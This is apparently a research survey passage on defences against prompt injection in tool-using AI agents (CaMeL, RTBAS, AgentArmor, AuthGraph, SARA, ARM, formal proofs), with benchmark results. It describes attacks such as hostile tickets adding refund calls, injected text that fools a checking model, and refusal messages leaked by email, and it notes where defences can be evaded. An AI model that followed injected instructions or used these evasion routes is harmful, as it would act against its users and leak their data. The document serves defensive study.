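Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed another defence, CaMeL, in 2025. A planning model turns the user's request into a program before it receives any tool results, so decisions that would otherwise happen inside the model become ordinary code. CaMeL enforces information-flow rules on that program as it runs. For Ana's question about a late order, the program might load the ticket, extract an order number and look up the address. A hostile ticket could supply the wrong number but could not add a refund step.

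The drawback is that the planning model has to predict what each tool will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that the system needed full descriptions of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. AgentDojo's default tool descriptions don't include this information. Developers only have to add it once, but a planner still can't write every step in advance if the task depends on what the agent finds.

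Later tests consistently show that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but their results differ on how many tasks it still completes. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that it completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 79% for an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the paper reports that CaMeL completed none with either of two models, one of which was GPT-4o mini. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports 25% on AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini and 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang, Li and Tian think CaMeL's strict data-flow rules are the likely cause, but missing output descriptions could also explain part of the difference.

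*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) tested several defences on newly generated attacks. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. A detector based on a language model let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against the detector, too few to rank them on security, but the difference in completed tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

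Reported resource use also varies. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. Wang, Li and Tian measured 7.2 times as many tokens in total and 9.2 times the running time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported model charges of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for Fides on 17 computer-use tasks.

### RTBAS removes what the model does not need

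RTBAS lets the model read untrusted text but removes the parts that the next step doesn't need:

1. A screener estimates which parts of the conversation matter for the next step.
2. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts.
3. It blanks out everything with a stricter label than the combined one.
4. The model proposes a tool call based on what remains.
5. If the combined label breaks the policy for that call, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

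Step 3 addresses the weakness of PRISM's "Ignored" label, which can be wrong when the value changes. If a hostile ticket causes the screener to mark it irrelevant, RTBAS blanks it out and the agent's model never reads it. If the screener marks the ticket relevant, the next call carries an untrusted label and has to pass the policy. A screener mistake can therefore spoil the task or cause needless questions, but it does not let untrusted text influence a call without a policy check.

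Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners, a language model and a small classifier that uses attention scores from an open model. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, both stopped every attack that violated the policy. In tests without attacks, completion fell by 10% with the language model and 7.4% with the classifier. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because many of them ask the agent to act on what it reads on an untrusted website. In these tests, RTBAS skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user. Real users could recover some of the lost tasks by approving the calls, but they could also approve an attack.

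Zhong and colleagues found one possible injection that RTBAS did not track. It was in text they had labelled as trusted because the user wrote it. Mistakes in the labels are harmful, even though the screener's mistakes may not be.

### AgentArmor builds a graph of the run

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies program analysis to the log of a running agent. Before each tool call takes effect, it turns the log into a program dependence graph, which shows how earlier items influenced later ones. A language model supplies the edges missing from the log by identifying, for each proposed call, the earlier text that led to the choice of tool and the text that supplied each argument.

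AgentArmor also has a registry that describes each tool's hidden effects. For example, cloning a code repository creates a local folder, which should inherit the repository's labels. AgentArmor then passes low, medium or high labels for integrity and confidentiality along the graph's edges and blocks a call if untrusted data influences something that requires trusted data. In the refund case, if the graph connects the choice of the refund tool to the ticket, AgentArmor can block the call even if the refund takes no arguments.

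On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%. It completed 72% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 73% for an undefended agent and 48% for CaMeL. AgentArmor reduces task completion more under attack because it stops the whole task when it detects an injection. With GPT-4o, it completed 48% of tasks across nine types of attack.

Most of AgentArmor's failures came from tasks in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. AgentArmor can allow or forbid this. Forbidding it catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate tasks. The AgentArmor paper also acknowledges that the model's judgements about dependencies may be wrong and may give attackers a way around the defence.

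### A second graph from a clean context

Wang, Li and Tian base an objection on this weakness. Their paper and AgentArmor share a first author, Peiran Wang. The model that builds AgentArmor's graph also reads the injected text, so a hostile ticket could include a sentence meant for that model, such as a claim that Ana had asked for the refund. The graph might then connect the refund to Ana's question, and AgentArmor would allow the call.

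The AuthGraph defence uses a checker to compare two graphs. One model builds a graph of what the agent did, but an injection may fool this model. Another model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and builds a graph of what the agent should do. This second graph contains the expected tools and, for each sensitive argument, the places its value may come from.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hostile hotel listing contains an instruction to use a particular flight code. The booking tool is expected, but the authorisation graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. The checker looks for the code in the raw output of that search and does not find it.

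With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks, compared with 79% without a defence. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion fell from 53% to 51%. Removing AuthGraph's check on where arguments come from raised attack success on AgentDojo to 18%.

The instructions that Wang, Li and Tian print for the checker nevertheless conflict with their example. If the checker can't find a value by text search, it uses a language model to judge the value. Under the instructions, this model should reject a value only if it can quote an injected command from the authorised tool's output, and failure to trace the value doesn't count as evidence. In the example, the hostile command is in the hotel listing, not in the authorised tool's output, so a model that followed the instructions would accept the false flight code.

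Untrusted text can also enter the context used to build the second graph. If a task depends on what the agent finds, the planner reads the actual tool result and extends the graph, although only with tools from a list fixed earlier. That list is also an input, and a hostile MCP server can write its own tool descriptions, but AuthGraph assumes that attackers can't do this. Its published comparison leaves out AgentArmor, so it does not measure how often an attacker could fool a single graph or how much the second one helps.

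### Who caused a call, and who allowed it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, from August 2026, criticises defences that block a call because outside text prompted it. If a user asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice, the file's identifier has to come from a search result. The same result may contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. Both influence the agent, but only the identifier helps with something the user authorised.

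The paper's system, SARA, therefore keeps three records:

- a contract derived from the user's request, with the permitted actions and their limits;
- a list of actions and arguments that outside text has proposed;
- a history of tool calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.

Once outside text has proposed an action, SARA reviews every later call that has a real effect. The call has to fit the contract, follow from the permitted history and have an acceptable source for each argument. A value proposed by outside text doesn't become legitimate just by appearing again. For example, if a web page tells the agent to email an address, and the agent later reads that address back from a saved note, the note does not count as permission.

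In the ticket assistant, SARA could accept an order number from the ticket because Ana's question requires one. It should reject a refund because Ana asked only where the order went.

These are the paper's results on AgentDyn:

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed without attack | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: tasks completed without attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: attacks that succeeded |
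|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 16.1% | 79% | 30.9% |
| CaMeL | 25% | 0.1% | 49% | 0.2% |
| AttriGuard | 47% | 1.0% | 64% | 1.2% |
| SARA | 56% | 0.2% | 67% | 0.6% |

SARA is slightly less secure than CaMeL but completes many more tasks, and it uses about twice as many input tokens as an undefended agent. Removing the list of proposed actions raised attack success with GPT-4o mini from 0.2% to 3.0%. Removing the history left attack success about the same, but the agent completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks under attack, which suggests that the history mainly helps SARA recognise legitimate calls.

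SARA's full review starts only after a language model detects a proposed action in outside text. If the model misses the proposal, later calls skip the full review. The tests used four fixed ways of wording an attack, none adapted to SARA. Texts without any command, like those that got past AttriGuard, would be a good test of SARA.

### What a refusal gives away

Blocking a call can itself leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injection that makes an agent try to read a protected file. The defence blocks the read, and the agent receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The injection then makes the agent email this fact to the attacker. The email contains no data from the file, so an ordinary label tracker does not flag it.

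Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked all three attacks in a small test, including this one. The rule is crude because it can flag a harmless call that follows a refusal and miss a harmful one that comes several steps later. A simpler precaution is to return the same message for every refusal and missing file, although a series of refused and successful calls could still reveal which resources exist.

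### What the proofs cover

Benchmarks can show that known attacks fail, but not that every attack will. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) provides definitions and proofs checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Requiring that nothing an attacker sees depend on the user's private data would be too strict for a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests, because its replies are supposed to reveal when the user is free.

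Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the difference between secrets s₁ and s₂ if

Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Sec is the user's private data, Act is what the attacker sends, and Obs is what the attacker sees. An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker does the same thing in two runs, one with each secret, and sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs, can also leak every pair of secrets that the real agent leaks.

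An injection that makes the calendar assistant send the calendar passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the injection also adds a password reset code to the reply, it fails, because no email could make the reference agent send that code.

The main result concerns a "fence", which removes tools from the agent. Every plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. If the fence goes up only after the agent has read a malicious email and then a secret, the injection can make the agent send the secret before the tools are removed. The fence also blocks legitimate work, because an agent that loses its email tool after reading a ticket can't reply to the customer.

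The theorem holds under several conditions:

- The program fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text, and the model cannot change that plan.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the controls.
- Each injection causes a single call, and the moments at which the model obeys do not depend on secrets or refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing or any refusals.
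- New sessions carry over nothing that the model retained from untrusted text, and attackers cannot write to trusted sources.

The basic theorem covers runs that end, and an extension covers runs that never end if a further condition holds. A real agent may try something else after a refusal, as in Chinaei's attack, and this behaviour falls outside the third condition.

Dongol also proves or refutes relative security for 25 small example agents, and some of the results apply directly to approval dialogs. If a user approves a reply but the approval permits any one email, an injected email can use up that approval and carry private data. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the injected email can't carry anything else. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

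Relative security also has a weakness. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guess at a secret is correct. The attacker could tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that sends the whole secret at once still counts as secure. Dongol defines a stricter version for such cases.

The proofs cover only leaks, not injections that delete records or issue refunds without revealing anything. They also exclude agents in which the model chooses every call, such as the ticket assistant, because these agents have no fixed plan to compare with. For the proofs to apply, the assistant's developer would have to replace the loop with a fixed series of steps, which would also prevent a ticket from adding a refund.
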